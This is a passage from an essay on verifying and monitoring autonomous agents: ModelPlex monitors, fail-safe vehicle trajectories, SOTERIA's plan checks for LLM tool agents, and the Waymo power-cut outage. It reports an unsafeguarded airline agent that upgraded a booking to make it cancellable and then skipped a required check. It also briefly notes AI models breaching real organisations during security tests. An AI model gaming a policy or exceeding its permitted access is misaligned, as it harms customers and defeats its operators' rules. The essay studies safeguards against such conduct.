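where d_wait is the longest delay before the agent starts the reaction, d_act is the longest time the action needs to take effect, and d_fail is the shortest time in which the process can cause a failure.

In a constructed example, an aircraft's traffic alarm sounds at least 20 seconds before a possible collision, and a climb takes up to 8 seconds to get the aircraft out of the way. The agent repeats its cycle of checks every 10 seconds. In the worst case, the alarm sounds just after the agent has checked it, so the whole response takes 10 + 8 = 18 seconds, which is within the 20-second limit. If the engineers add more checks and the cycle grows to 15 seconds, the response could take 23 seconds, which would be too late even though the plan still includes the right reaction to the alarm.

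CIRCA therefore uses a scheduler to try to arrange all the checks and actions so that each one meets its deadline. If it can't, the planner has to choose different actions. A separate processor carries out the schedule, so a long search for the next plan never delays a reaction to present danger. According to Musliner and Krebsbach, each plan must keep the system within a given set of states, make it safe in all of them, and achieve the current goal. If a plan meets the first two conditions, the planner can take as long as it needs to produce the next one, whereas a replanner in the middle of a shipping lane has limited time.

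During execution, CIRCA runs only the sensor tests it needs to tell the modelled states apart, because the planner removes all others to save time. Suppose that in the model the traffic alarm always means an aircraft is ahead or below, so the agent tests only for the alarm before climbing. If an aircraft approaches from above, the alarm sounds, the test passes, and the agent climbs towards it. The timing can fail too, since an 18-second response is too slow if an aircraft can arrive within 12 seconds of the alarm.

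Planning for every modelled danger can also produce more reactions than a schedule can hold. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 2013; originally from 1996) gives the example of an aircraft flying into a tornado, which is possible but could damage the aircraft in so many ways that even listing them would be difficult. The paper adds probabilities to the model so that the planner can drop very unlikely states when the schedule is too full. CIRCA watches for the dropped states and makes a new plan if it reaches one.

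This makes room for reactions to more likely dangers, but the guarantee no longer covers the dropped states. It also brings back the time pressure that CIRCA was meant to avoid, because an aircraft in a tornado needs a new plan quickly. Atkins and colleagues acknowledge that handling unexpected states will require limits on planning time.

### ModelPlex: testing whether the model still fits

CIRCA uses its sensors to choose between reactions, but not to test whether its model is right. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) take a model that engineers have already proved safe and derive from it a monitor that tests whether the model is right.

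Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x, which can be at most m, and sets the flow f. A positive flow fills the tank and a negative one drains it, by at most 1 litre per second. The controller runs again after at most T seconds. In the model, it may choose any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

and the level then changes at the rate f. The proof that the tank can't overflow is short. At most T seconds pass before the next decision, so at most m − x litres can flow in, which is exactly the space left.

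The monitor compares two readings in a row. Let x be the earlier level, x⁺ the later one, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time between the readings. The monitor tests whether

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T

x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The first line tests the controller's choice. The second tests whether the water behaved as the model predicts, and the third tests whether the controller ran on time. The last line rules out negative amounts of water.

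Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 95, and T is 10 seconds. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses 0.4, so the level should be 99 after ten seconds. But someone has left a hose running into the tank, which adds another 0.05 litres per second, so the level reaches 99.5. The tank hasn't overflowed, so a monitor that tested only for overflow would not detect the problem. The ModelPlex monitor detects that the level differs from the predicted 99 and switches to a safe action, such as draining the tank.

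Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the safety condition itself is a mistake because the harm has already happened by the time the condition is false. Monitoring the invariant, the condition that the proof shows to be true after every cycle, also detects problems too late. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer shows that the controller can keep the system safe.

The monitor has an advantage over a robust plan because it doesn't need a list of things that could go wrong. A hose, heavy rain and a stuck valve all show up as a wrong water level.

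The method for deriving the monitor uses the model twice. The safety proof establishes a statement of the form

φ → [α*]ψ

which means that if φ is true at the start, then ψ is true after every possible run of the model α, repeated any number of times. For the monitor, the question is whether at least one run of the model leads from the earlier reading to the later one:

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

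A theorem prover can't prove this statement in general, because it is true for some pairs of readings and false for others. But the prover can simplify it to an arithmetic formula, which serves as the monitor. The difficult reasoning happens in advance, so during execution the system only has to put the readings into the formula.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state that satisfies φ and every pair of readings passes, the latest state is safe. Each passing pair corresponds to a run of the model, and joining these runs gives another run, which the original proof covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, uses the same kind of monitor to connect driving software to a verified model, and describes the later state as inheriting the safety proof.

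But a comparison of two readings can come too late. Suppose someone empties a three-litre bucket into the tank instead of leaving the hose on. The level goes from 95 to 102 within one cycle, and the tank overflows before the monitor takes its next reading. ModelPlex therefore has two further monitors that work before the controller's choice takes effect. A controller monitor tests whether the model allows the choice. A prediction monitor tests whether the choice would still be safe if the world departed from the model by a limited amount. With a limit of δ litres per second, the test for the tank is roughly

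x + (f + δ)T ≤ m

If δ is 0.3, the controller can choose a flow of at most 0.2, and the tank has just enough room for the bucket. If δ is 0.05, the monitor accepts a flow of 0.4 and the bucket makes the tank overflow. Engineers have to choose δ in advance, and a larger value makes the system more cautious all the time. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

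The fallback has the same limit. In the earlier example, the warehouse robot on a wet loading dock starts to brake 4.2 metres from the edge at 4 m/s. After a tenth of a second, its speed should be 3.8 m/s, but on the wet floor it is 3.9. A ModelPlex monitor would detect the difference at once, but by then the robot needs about 7.6 metres to stop and has 3.8, so no safe action is left. To save the robot, the engineers would have had to allow for weak brakes in the model, so that the robot started braking much earlier. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to systems whose sensors give incomplete information, similarly makes recovery depend on the fallback starting as soon as the violation does.

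A monitor derived from a bad model can still be useful. In the "friendly" model described earlier, for example, obstacles never stand still, so a ModelPlex monitor for that model would raise an alarm as soon as one did. But the fallback would come from the same model, so nobody could be sure it was safe.

The monitor also doesn't check anything that the model has no variable for. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the original guarantee still holds, since a change in the water's temperature doesn't affect a proof about its level. But if the water becomes contaminated, the proof doesn't cover it and the monitor won't detect it. Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required exactly 99 litres would trigger the fallback constantly. Engineers have to include the expected errors in the model and prove that version safe.

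In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Platzer compares ModelPlex's monitors with the Simplex architecture, which also hands over to a safer controller. ModelPlex derives its monitors from the verified model and proves them correct, and the monitors check the behaviour of the physical environment as well as the controller's choices. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extend the proof to the program that runs on the machine and test the result on robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during execution.

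### Fail-safe trajectories: always having a way to stop

One model can describe a water tank for its whole life, but a car meets different roads and traffic every day. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that there are about 10⁸² traffic situations, even with only ten other road users, five lanes and 20 possible values for each measurement. That is too many to verify before the car leaves the factory, so they have the car produce a new proof in every planning cycle, covering its current situation and the next few seconds.

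Each cycle has five steps:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory. It may assume that other cars will keep going at their present speed.
2. The safety system calculates every place that each other road user could be at each future moment, given physical limits and traffic rules.
3. It keeps the first part of the proposed trajectory and adds a fail-safe ending, such as braking to a stop or moving onto the hard shoulder.
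4. It checks that the car can't touch anyone along this combined route.
5. If the route passes, the car stores it and drives its first part. If the system can't find a route that passes, the car follows the fail-safe ending of the last one that did.

Let O_car(t) be the set of points the car might occupy at time t, allowing for errors in its sensors and steering. Let O_others(t) be the set of points that anyone else might occupy. The check in step 4 is

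O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to h

where h is the length of the combined route in seconds.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same reasoning as an induction. The car starts with a verified way to stop. In each cycle it either finds a new one or uses the one it has, so it always has one. Chrpa and colleagues' underwater vehicle similarly leaves a safe state only when it has a robust plan for reaching another. A car in traffic rarely passes through a state where it could wait forever, so it has to keep verifying new ways to stop while it moves.

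In one of Pek and colleagues' tests, a car follows another on a motorway at 23 m/s, and a vehicle in the next lane might cut in. The fail-safe trajectory takes the car onto the shoulder. In a second test, a pedestrian steps into the road against a red light, and the car avoids them by following its fail-safe trajectory. The calculations took 16 and 14 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, fast enough to repeat many times a second.

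Because the car only drives routes that have passed the check, the ordinary planner can use machine learning, and engineers can change it without certifying it again. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, lets a language model make driving decisions. It predicts the most likely movements of other vehicles to help the car follow traffic rules, but for safety it considers every movement in the predicted sets and calculates fail-safe solutions in parallel.

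Pek and colleagues also store the last verified trajectory in a separate memory, so the car can fall back on it if the hardware that calculates new ones fails.

Pek and colleagues' proof assumes that other road users follow certain rules, such as not reversing in a lane or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. If someone breaks one of these rules, the system drops that assumption for that road user and predicts a larger set of movements. But the system checked its stored fail-safe trajectory under the original assumption. If an oncoming car suddenly crosses the centre line, the stored trajectory may lead straight into it, and the system may not have time to find another.

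Physical limits can be wrong as well. In the tests, the limit on pedestrian acceleration is 0.6 m/s², so someone walking at 1.4 m/s is predicted to cover at most 4 metres in the next two seconds. A person who breaks into a run at 2 m/s² covers 6.8 metres and leaves the predicted set. Raising the limit would fix this case, but it would also enlarge the predicted sets and make the car brake more often for people who are only walking.

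How hard the car brakes when it stops is a similar choice. A car travelling at 13.8 m/s, about 50 km/h, needs 1.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², and almost 3.5 seconds at a more comfortable 4 m/s². The check has to cover the whole stop, and the area other people could reach grows quickly in the extra time. *Tackling Occlusions* warns that too comfortable a fail-safe trajectory can make the car too cautious, and its tests use 4 m/s² as a compromise.

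In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff presented a later version of the method. They call its guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident if other road users obey the traffic rules. The guarantee doesn't cover collisions that other people cause by breaking the rules. The Technical University of Munich, where the group works, announced that the system prevented accidents in simulations without making the car drive worse (TUM (2020) quotes Althoff on the results). Those simulations used realistic traffic, but they can't be used to measure how often real people move in ways that the predictions exclude.

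### SOTERIA: a plan that a language model writes

In the three designs so far, the outside world threatens the agent through physical movement. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a proof and a monitor for agents that work with databases and files. Their main example is an airline assistant with four tools:

- Get-Resv looks up a reservation.
- No-Flown returns "true" if none of the reservation's flights has been flown.
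- Hours-Diff calculates how long ago the customer made the booking.
- Cancel-Resv cancels the reservation.

The simplified policy in the example has two rules. Before cancelling, the agent must check that no flight has been flown, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. Cancel-Resv doesn't enforce either rule, so the agent has to follow them itself.

A language model first turns the airline's written policy into formal rules, which people then check and correct. The rule about flown flights becomes

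∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

Before every cancellation, a call to No-Flown for the same reservation must have returned "true". Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition that describes the inputs the tool needs and a postcondition that describes the result it guarantees.

When a customer asks to cancel a reservation, the language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph in which each step leads to the next through a tool call or a decision, and a guard is a condition that decides which way to go. The first plan in the example is:

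1. Look up the reservation with Get-Resv.
2. Calculate the time since booking with Hours-Diff.
3. If it is 24 hours or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop and refuse the request.
4. Cancel the reservation with Cancel-Resv.

The plan looks sensible but never calls No-Flown. SOTERIA translates it into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, which checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through the plan obeys the policy. This plan never gets stuck because the two branches in step 3 cover every possible number of hours.

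To check the policy, the verifier keeps a simulated log of the calls along each path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a call to Cancel-Resv but none to No-Flown, so the path breaks the rule. SOTERIA rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the language model. The model can then add a call to No-Flown after the lookup and resubmit the plan. The agent hasn't called any tools yet, so the mistake doesn't affect the customer.

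A monitor would also have caught this mistake, since it could detect the missing call when the agent tried to cancel. The advantage of checking the whole plan is clearer in a run that He and colleagues recorded without any safeguards. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether any flights had been flown. A monitor enforcing the flown-status rule would have blocked the cancellation only after the upgrade, whereas a check of the complete plan would have found the missing call before the agent changed anything.

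Checking the plan also helps with rules about what must happen after an action. One rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, a monitor can't determine whether the agent will read it later, but the verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes that step.

During execution, SpecMonitor checks the precondition of each proposed call and blocks the call if adding it to the record of past calls would break a rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the language model the reason and the remaining steps of the plan, so the model can continue. The model may depart from the plan, for example to look up a second reservation that the customer mentions, because SpecMonitor enforces the rules either way. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan within a fixed number of attempts, SOTERIA uses the best one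 it has and relies on SpecMonitor for the rest. For high-stakes work, a strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls they contain.

### Why a broken contract ends the run

SOTERIA's response depends on the type of failure. If SpecMonitor blocks a call, the agent can try something else. If a call fails because of a network timeout, the agent can try again. But if a result violates the tool's postcondition, SOTERIA ends the run.

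The reason is that the proof uses the postconditions as facts. Let Σ be everything the verifier knows before a call, g the guard on that step, and Q the tool's postcondition. After the call, the verifier knows

Σ′ = Σ ∧ g ∧ Q

and it uses Σ′ to check the steps that follow. Suppose a plan cancels a reservation and then refunds the customer. Cancel-Resv promises to return a reservation whose status is "cancelled", so the proof treats the reservation as cancelled when the agent reaches the refund. If the tool returns a reservation that is still active, Q is false, and so is Σ′. The proof of the remaining steps started from something untrue, and if the agent carried on, it might refund a customer who can still take the flight.

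A blocked call is less serious than a broken contract because it shows only that the language model made a mistake. The contracts may still be accurate, and the plan is still a good guide. A broken contract means that the model of the tools is wrong, and SOTERIA has no second model to fall back on. ModelPlex, by contrast, must act when its model fails, because a water tank keeps filling while the controller computes its next action.

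When a refund request times out, the refund may have gone through and only the reply been lost, so an agent that tries again could pay the customer twice. The missing reply doesn't contradict the contract, so it wouldn't cause SOTERIA to stop.

### A flight that departs after the check

Now suppose the language model has corrected its plan, and Dafny has verified it. In a constructed example, the run goes like this:

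| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent looks up the reservation. |
| 14:01 | No-Flown returns "true". |
| 14:02 | Hours-Diff returns 12, so the agent may cancel. It asks the customer to confirm. |
| 14:10 | The flight departs. |
| 14:20 | The customer confirms, and the agent calls Cancel-Resv. |

SpecMonitor looks for an earlier call to No-Flown that returned "true" for the same reservation. It finds the one from 14:01 and allows the cancellation. Cancel-Resv then returns a reservation marked "cancelled", as its contract specifies. Every check has passed, but the agent has cancelled a reservation for a flight that is already in the air. He and colleagues report no rule violations in their 207 test tasks, but they would also count this run as free of violations because it satisfies the formal rule.

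The airline's policy is about the flight, but the formal rule covers the order of the agent's calls, so the two agree only if the flight's status stays the same between the check and the cancellation. SOTERIA's formal description of the agent implicitly assumes this, because it allows the environment to change only when the agent calls a tool. Weld and Etzioni's planner had the same limitation.

The other safeguards don't help. No-Flown met its contract, because its answer was correct at 14:01 and the contract doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay correct. Verifying the plan again would use the same rules and give the same result. The strict mode would also allow the cancellation, because it relies on stored results.

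The 24-hour rule can fail in the same way. If the customer booked 23 hours and 50 minutes before the agent's check, the booking is too old by the time the customer confirms. Calling Hours-Diff again wouldn't necessarily help, because the example plan receives the current time as an input at the start and never updates it. Another example rule from He and colleagues requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup. This stops the language model from inventing an amount, but the agent can still use one that is out of date.

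One way to improve the rule is to add a time limit:

c.time − c′.time ≤ 5 seconds

The agent would then have to call No-Flown again after the customer confirms. Dafny can't prove in advance how quickly the customer will answer, but a monitor can enforce the limit if the record of calls includes times. SOTERIA's record doesn't include them. The flight could still depart within the five seconds, but a shorter gap makes this much less likely, as the earlier calculation of stale checks showed.

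The agent could also test a condition that changes more slowly. If it cancels only when departure is at least 30 minutes away, the result of the check stays valid for half an hour unless the flight leaves early.

The most direct solution is to change Cancel-Resv so that the airline's database checks the flight's status and cancels the reservation in a single operation. No other change to the database can then come between the check and the cancellation. The check can still be wrong if the airline records departures late. If a flight leaves at 14:10 and the database still lists it as waiting at 14:20, a cancellation requested at 14:20 goes through.

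## Can the relevant events be listed in advance?

SOTERIA let an agent cancel a reservation for a flight already in the air because its model had no event for a departure between two tool calls. An engineer who thinks of this event can add it to the model, but will miss others.

John McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. People can keep adding conditions until the rule for using the boat is too long to use, and somebody will still think of another.

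McCarthy's own solution was to let the agent assume that nothing is wrong unless it has a reason to think otherwise. In a notation he used later, the rule for the boat is

boat ∧ ¬ab → can-cross

where ab means that something is abnormal. The agent takes ab to be false unless the facts it knows imply that it is true, and it withdraws its conclusion if it learns that the oars are missing. This is a sensible way to plan a river crossing, but it can't prove that the crossing is safe, because the conclusion depends on what the agent hasn't heard.

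Driverless taxis have the same problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo, which is expanding to 15 US cities and beyond, keeps finding its cars in situations they have no planned response for.

### Bounding events instead of predicting them

The main reply to McCarthy is that a safety proof doesn't require predicting which events will happen. A robust plan, for example, allows for any modelled event at any time, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of where a ship will go. The proof applies if the actual sequence of events is one that the model allows.

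A bound can also cover causes that nobody thought of, as ModelPlex's allowance for extra water in a tank does. McCarthy's list of causes never ends, but a list of their effects on a few variables can be much shorter.

But a bound is a claim about the world, and it can be wrong. An event may exceed it or affect something that isn't in the model.

Engineers can choose wider bounds so that fewer events exceed them, but then fewer plans pass the check. In a constructed example, a ship patrols a column of five cells, from l-1-3 to l-5-3, and an underwater vehicle must pass through l-1-3. The vehicle spends one turn in the column, so it can enter only if the ship is too far away to reach it in that turn.

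| Most cells the ship can move in one turn | Ship positions that let the vehicle cross, out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

If the engineers allow for a ship that moves four cells in a turn, the vehicle never crosses, even if no ship in those waters has ever gone that fast. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) makes the same point about a Mars rover, which might never move if it assumed that there could be a sand pit anywhere.

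Knowing the cause of an event can help a planner prevent it. In Blythe's delivery problem, a package left unprotected at an airport has a 10% chance of getting lost each hour. Because the model includes the condition that only unprotected packages get lost, the planner can add steps to rent a locker and store the package there until the taxi arrives. If the model left out that condition, no plan could rule out the loss.

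Even a complete list of events doesn't show every way a plan can fail, because events can combine. Blythe points out that finding all the event sequences that could make a plan fail is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. His program looks for only some of these sequences.

### When the assumption is false

A safety proof establishes A → G, where A is the assumption about the environment and G is the guarantee. If A is false, the implication is true whether or not G is true.

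This matters most when an algorithm builds the controller from the specification, a method known as reactive synthesis. The specification A → G does not favor controllers that behave sensibly after A has failed. Once A has failed, an underwater vehicle that switches off in the shipping lane satisfies the specification as well as one that heads for shelter. The controller may also be able to make A false. If A is the assumption that a door will keep opening, a robot can satisfy the specification by holding the door shut, whatever else it does.

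*Resilience to Intermittent Assumption Violations in Reactive Synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) describes a way to produce controllers that keep their guarantees when an assumption occasionally fails. The method rewrites the specification so that an existing synthesis algorithm, fast enough for many practical problems, produces such a controller. Tolerating more violations of one assumption can mean tolerating fewer of another, so the method also gives the designer a list of the best available compromises.

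The ship example shows why limiting the number of unusual moves can be better than assuming a wider bound on every move. Suppose the ship patrols a longer column of eight cells, and a slow vehicle crossing at one end needs three turns to get clear. The ship normally moves one cell per turn but may occasionally move two. If the engineers assume it can always move two, it could cover six cells while the vehicle is in danger. If they allow for only one fast move during the crossing, it could cover four. The vehicle can then cross when the ship is five cells away, which the wider bound would forbid.

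*Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) describes robot controllers that can continue after an event that their assumptions excluded, if there is an acceptable way to do so. The system also revises the assumptions to fit what it observed.

Both methods start with assumptions somebody wrote down, and both work only if a violation shows up in a variable the system tracks. People can also be wrong about assumptions that seem to be under their control. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

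### Working out what happened

An agent may notice that a prediction has failed without seeing the event that caused the failure. In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover saw that it was covering less ground on a Martian dune than they expected. They couldn't fully observe its surroundings, but concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and made a plan to free it.

Molineaux and colleagues wrote a program, DiscoverHistory, that reasons in a similar way. In their model, an event always happens as soon as its preconditions are true, so surprises come only from facts that the agent can't observe. Suppose a rover tries to drive from L0 to L1, but its next observation shows that it is still at L0. The program can resolve the contradiction in three ways:

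- It can add an event that would have changed the rover's location in the meantime.
- It can remove an event that it had predicted, as long as it can find a precondition that might have been false.
- It can suppose that some hidden fact was different from the beginning.

In this case, the program removes the predicted move. The move's relevant preconditions were that the rover was at L0 and that there was no pit there. The rover had observed that it was at L0, so the program assumes there was a pit, which the rover's sensors can't detect. It chooses the explanation that needs the fewest changes, then makes a new plan that accounts for the pit.

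Molineaux and colleagues tested the program on 25 random problems in each of two domains. They compared it with an agent that also replanned whenever a prediction failed but didn't look for the cause. The program achieved 78.7% of goals in the rover domain, compared with 65.3% for the other agent. In the other domain, where satellites could have fuel leaks and other faults, it achieved 76.0%, compared with 52.5%. When they made hazards more common in the rover domain, the program achieved goals 50% more often than the other agent.

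The agent begins by assuming that every fact it can't observe is false, which is close to McCarthy's default. This works well for sand pits because the rover can dig itself out, although digging uses a lot of energy. It would work badly for a hidden danger that destroys the rover, because the rover could not then explain what had happened.

The program can infer only the kinds of event already in its model. If a wheel motor burned out and the model had no such event, the program might wrongly infer a pit and waste energy on digging. If it finds no explanation, it discards the history and starts again from the latest observation. Inference therefore reduces the need to know where and when an event will happen, but somebody still has to list the types of event in advance.

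### Proving what the agent chooses

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid making claims about the outside world. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016), they separate the part of the system that makes decisions from the parts that sense and steer. The decision-making part is a program with explicit beliefs and goals. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, supplies it with different combinations of incoming information and checks what it chooses. For every action a, the property to prove might be

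always (choose(a) → ¬believes(unsafe(a)))

The agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but the proof does not cover whether the action turns out well.

The argument for making claims about a decision-making program's choices is that engineers have the whole program, whereas nobody has a complete description of the world. An event that nobody listed therefore can't make such a claim false. People judge pilots in a similar way after an accident, by asking whether the decision was reasonable given what the pilot knew.

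The property guarantees little. If the vehicle believes the ship is in l-3-3 when it is really in l-2-3, the vehicle can enter l-1-3 and be destroyed without violating the property. An agent with no beliefs about ships satisfies it even more easily. To make the property useful, engineers have to decide which dangers the agent should have beliefs about, which brings back much of the problem of listing events. They also need separate evidence that the sensors support those beliefs.

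Even so, the proof can narrow the search for a cause after an accident. Cruise said its car pulled over in San Francisco because the software had misclassified the collision. A car like that might pass a check on its choices, and investigators would then examine how it perceived the crash.

### Getting a description into the model

Even if people know which events matter, they still have to put them into a form a planner can use. Language models can now do some of this work, but Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in their survey. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

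The benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) asks language models to translate descriptions of tasks such as stacking blocks. It compares the meaning of each translation with that of a correct one, so a model can use different wording without losing marks. A computer could parse 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

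So about three-quarters of the solvable problems were the wrong ones. A planner could find a plan for any of them, and a proof about that plan could be valid, without anything in the planner's output showing the mistake.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. The benchmark also covers only the starting state and the goal, so it doesn't measure how well a language model would list outside events. Listing events may be harder, because the person who describes the task may leave some out, and even a perfectly faithful translation would then omit them.

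### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. In a January filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) called the circumstances "a novel challenge" for its fleet.

But Waymo's cars were already designed to handle dark traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published after the power cut, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and it said they had worked well in smaller outages.

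According to the filing, some traffic lights were out by noon, but requests to staff didn't rise far above their usual number until about 5 pm. Staff then took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how many were due to dark signals.

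Each car did what its designers intended, but the procedure relied on a person answering quickly, and the chance of that depended on how many other cars were sending requests at the same time. Waymo hasn't published a formal proof that assumes a quick answer, but the effect was similar to violating an assumption in such a proof.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 18 requests a minute. If 17 arrive each minute, they can more or less keep up. If 24 arrive, the backlog grows by 6 a minute and reaches 360 after an hour, so a car making a new request has to wait 20 minutes. Requests have risen by only about 40%, and no junction has become harder to cross. Neither a test with one car at one dark signal nor a small outage would reveal the problem.

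City records describe a worse day than Waymo does. Waymo said that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early hours. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. The record doesn't explain why the car had stopped, so both statements could be true.

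Later that afternoon, a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

Some of the other numbers also need care. A summary of a city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This looks like a confusion of stops with cars, since only 829 cars entered the area. The same summary counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car, close to the 62 that a Waymo spokesperson gave in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

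A power cut of this size had also happened before. On 20 December 2003, exactly 22 years earlier, a fire at PG&E's Mission Substation cut off more than 100,000 customers, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. The 2025 fire was at the same substation and affected about 130,000, as NBC Palm Springs' *Weekend Substation Fire Knocked Out Power to 130,000 in San Francisco* (2025) reported. There had also been a warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response.

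The combination of a power cut this large and a large driverless fleet was new. There were no robotaxis during the 2003 outage, but by 2025 there were hundreds, and they relied on a shared group of remote assistants, which The Voice of San Francisco puts at about 70 people. Waymo's word "novel" is fair in this sense. But the event itself was foreseen, and Waymo could have foreseen its scale, since it knew the size of its own fleet and could have looked up the earlier outage.

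Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes should help in another power cut. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now require some proof that the company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also block roads and bring down communications, and a car might then receive neither the blackout warning nor an answer to its request.

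Flooding has since caused two opposite problems for Waymo's robotaxis. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco blocked junctions, apparently because they couldn't or wouldn't drive through the water. A flooded road is easy to list in advance, but engineers also have to decide how much water a car should enter. If they set the limit too low, the car may stop and block an ambulance.

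## What it costs to plan for every outcome

Adding an event to a model may take only a few lines, but it can double the number of outcomes a planner has to consider after every action. If each of k events may or may not happen between two actions, and none interferes with the others, an action can have up to 2ᵏ outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten events. Chrpa and colleagues expected that planning for every outcome might be feasible only for "toy problems".

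### Counting states instead of histories

Suppose ten ships each sail back and forth between two cells, and any of them may move after each action an underwater vehicle takes. After five actions there are 1,024⁵ possible histories, or about 10¹⁵. At a million histories a second, a planner would need about 36 years to examine them all.

But the ships have only 1,024 possible arrangements, however long the vehicle has been at sea. A ship that has moved twice is back where it started, and the vehicle's best action is the same as if the ship had never moved. If the vehicle can be in any of 16 cells, there are at most 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 states in which it is intact. With five possible actions in each state (four moves and waiting), the planner has at most 16,384 × 5 × 1,024 outcomes to examine, or about 84 million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

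The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of distinct states. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), an algorithm can solve a fully observable Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. *Computational complexity of classical planning* (Helmert, 2009) gives the same result for classical planning, but distinguishes the number of states from the length of the task's description. A description lists variables, and each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Going from ten ships to twenty raises the number of outcomes from 84 million to about 88 trillion.

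Histories that end in the same state are interchangeable only if the goal and the safety rules depend only on the current state. A rule against sending messages after reading a file also depends on the past, so the model needs another variable to record whether the agent has read a file.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

A plan can "work" in several senses when actions have more than one outcome. The usual terms come from *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003), and Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (2014), in *SAP Speaks PDDL*, summarise them. If R is the set of states that the agent could reach while following its policy, the policy is

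- weak if at least one possible run reaches the goal,
- strong cyclic if the policy could still lead to the goal from every state in R, though it may repeat actions along the way,
- strong if every run reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps.

In a constructed example, the underwater vehicle has to collect a rock from a ledge, and it has three ways to try.

| What the vehicle does | Possible outcomes | Kind of solution |
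|---|---|---|
| Pull hard | The rock comes free, or the arm breaks | Weak |
| Grip gently, and try again after a slip | The grip holds, or the rock stays where it was | Strong cyclic |
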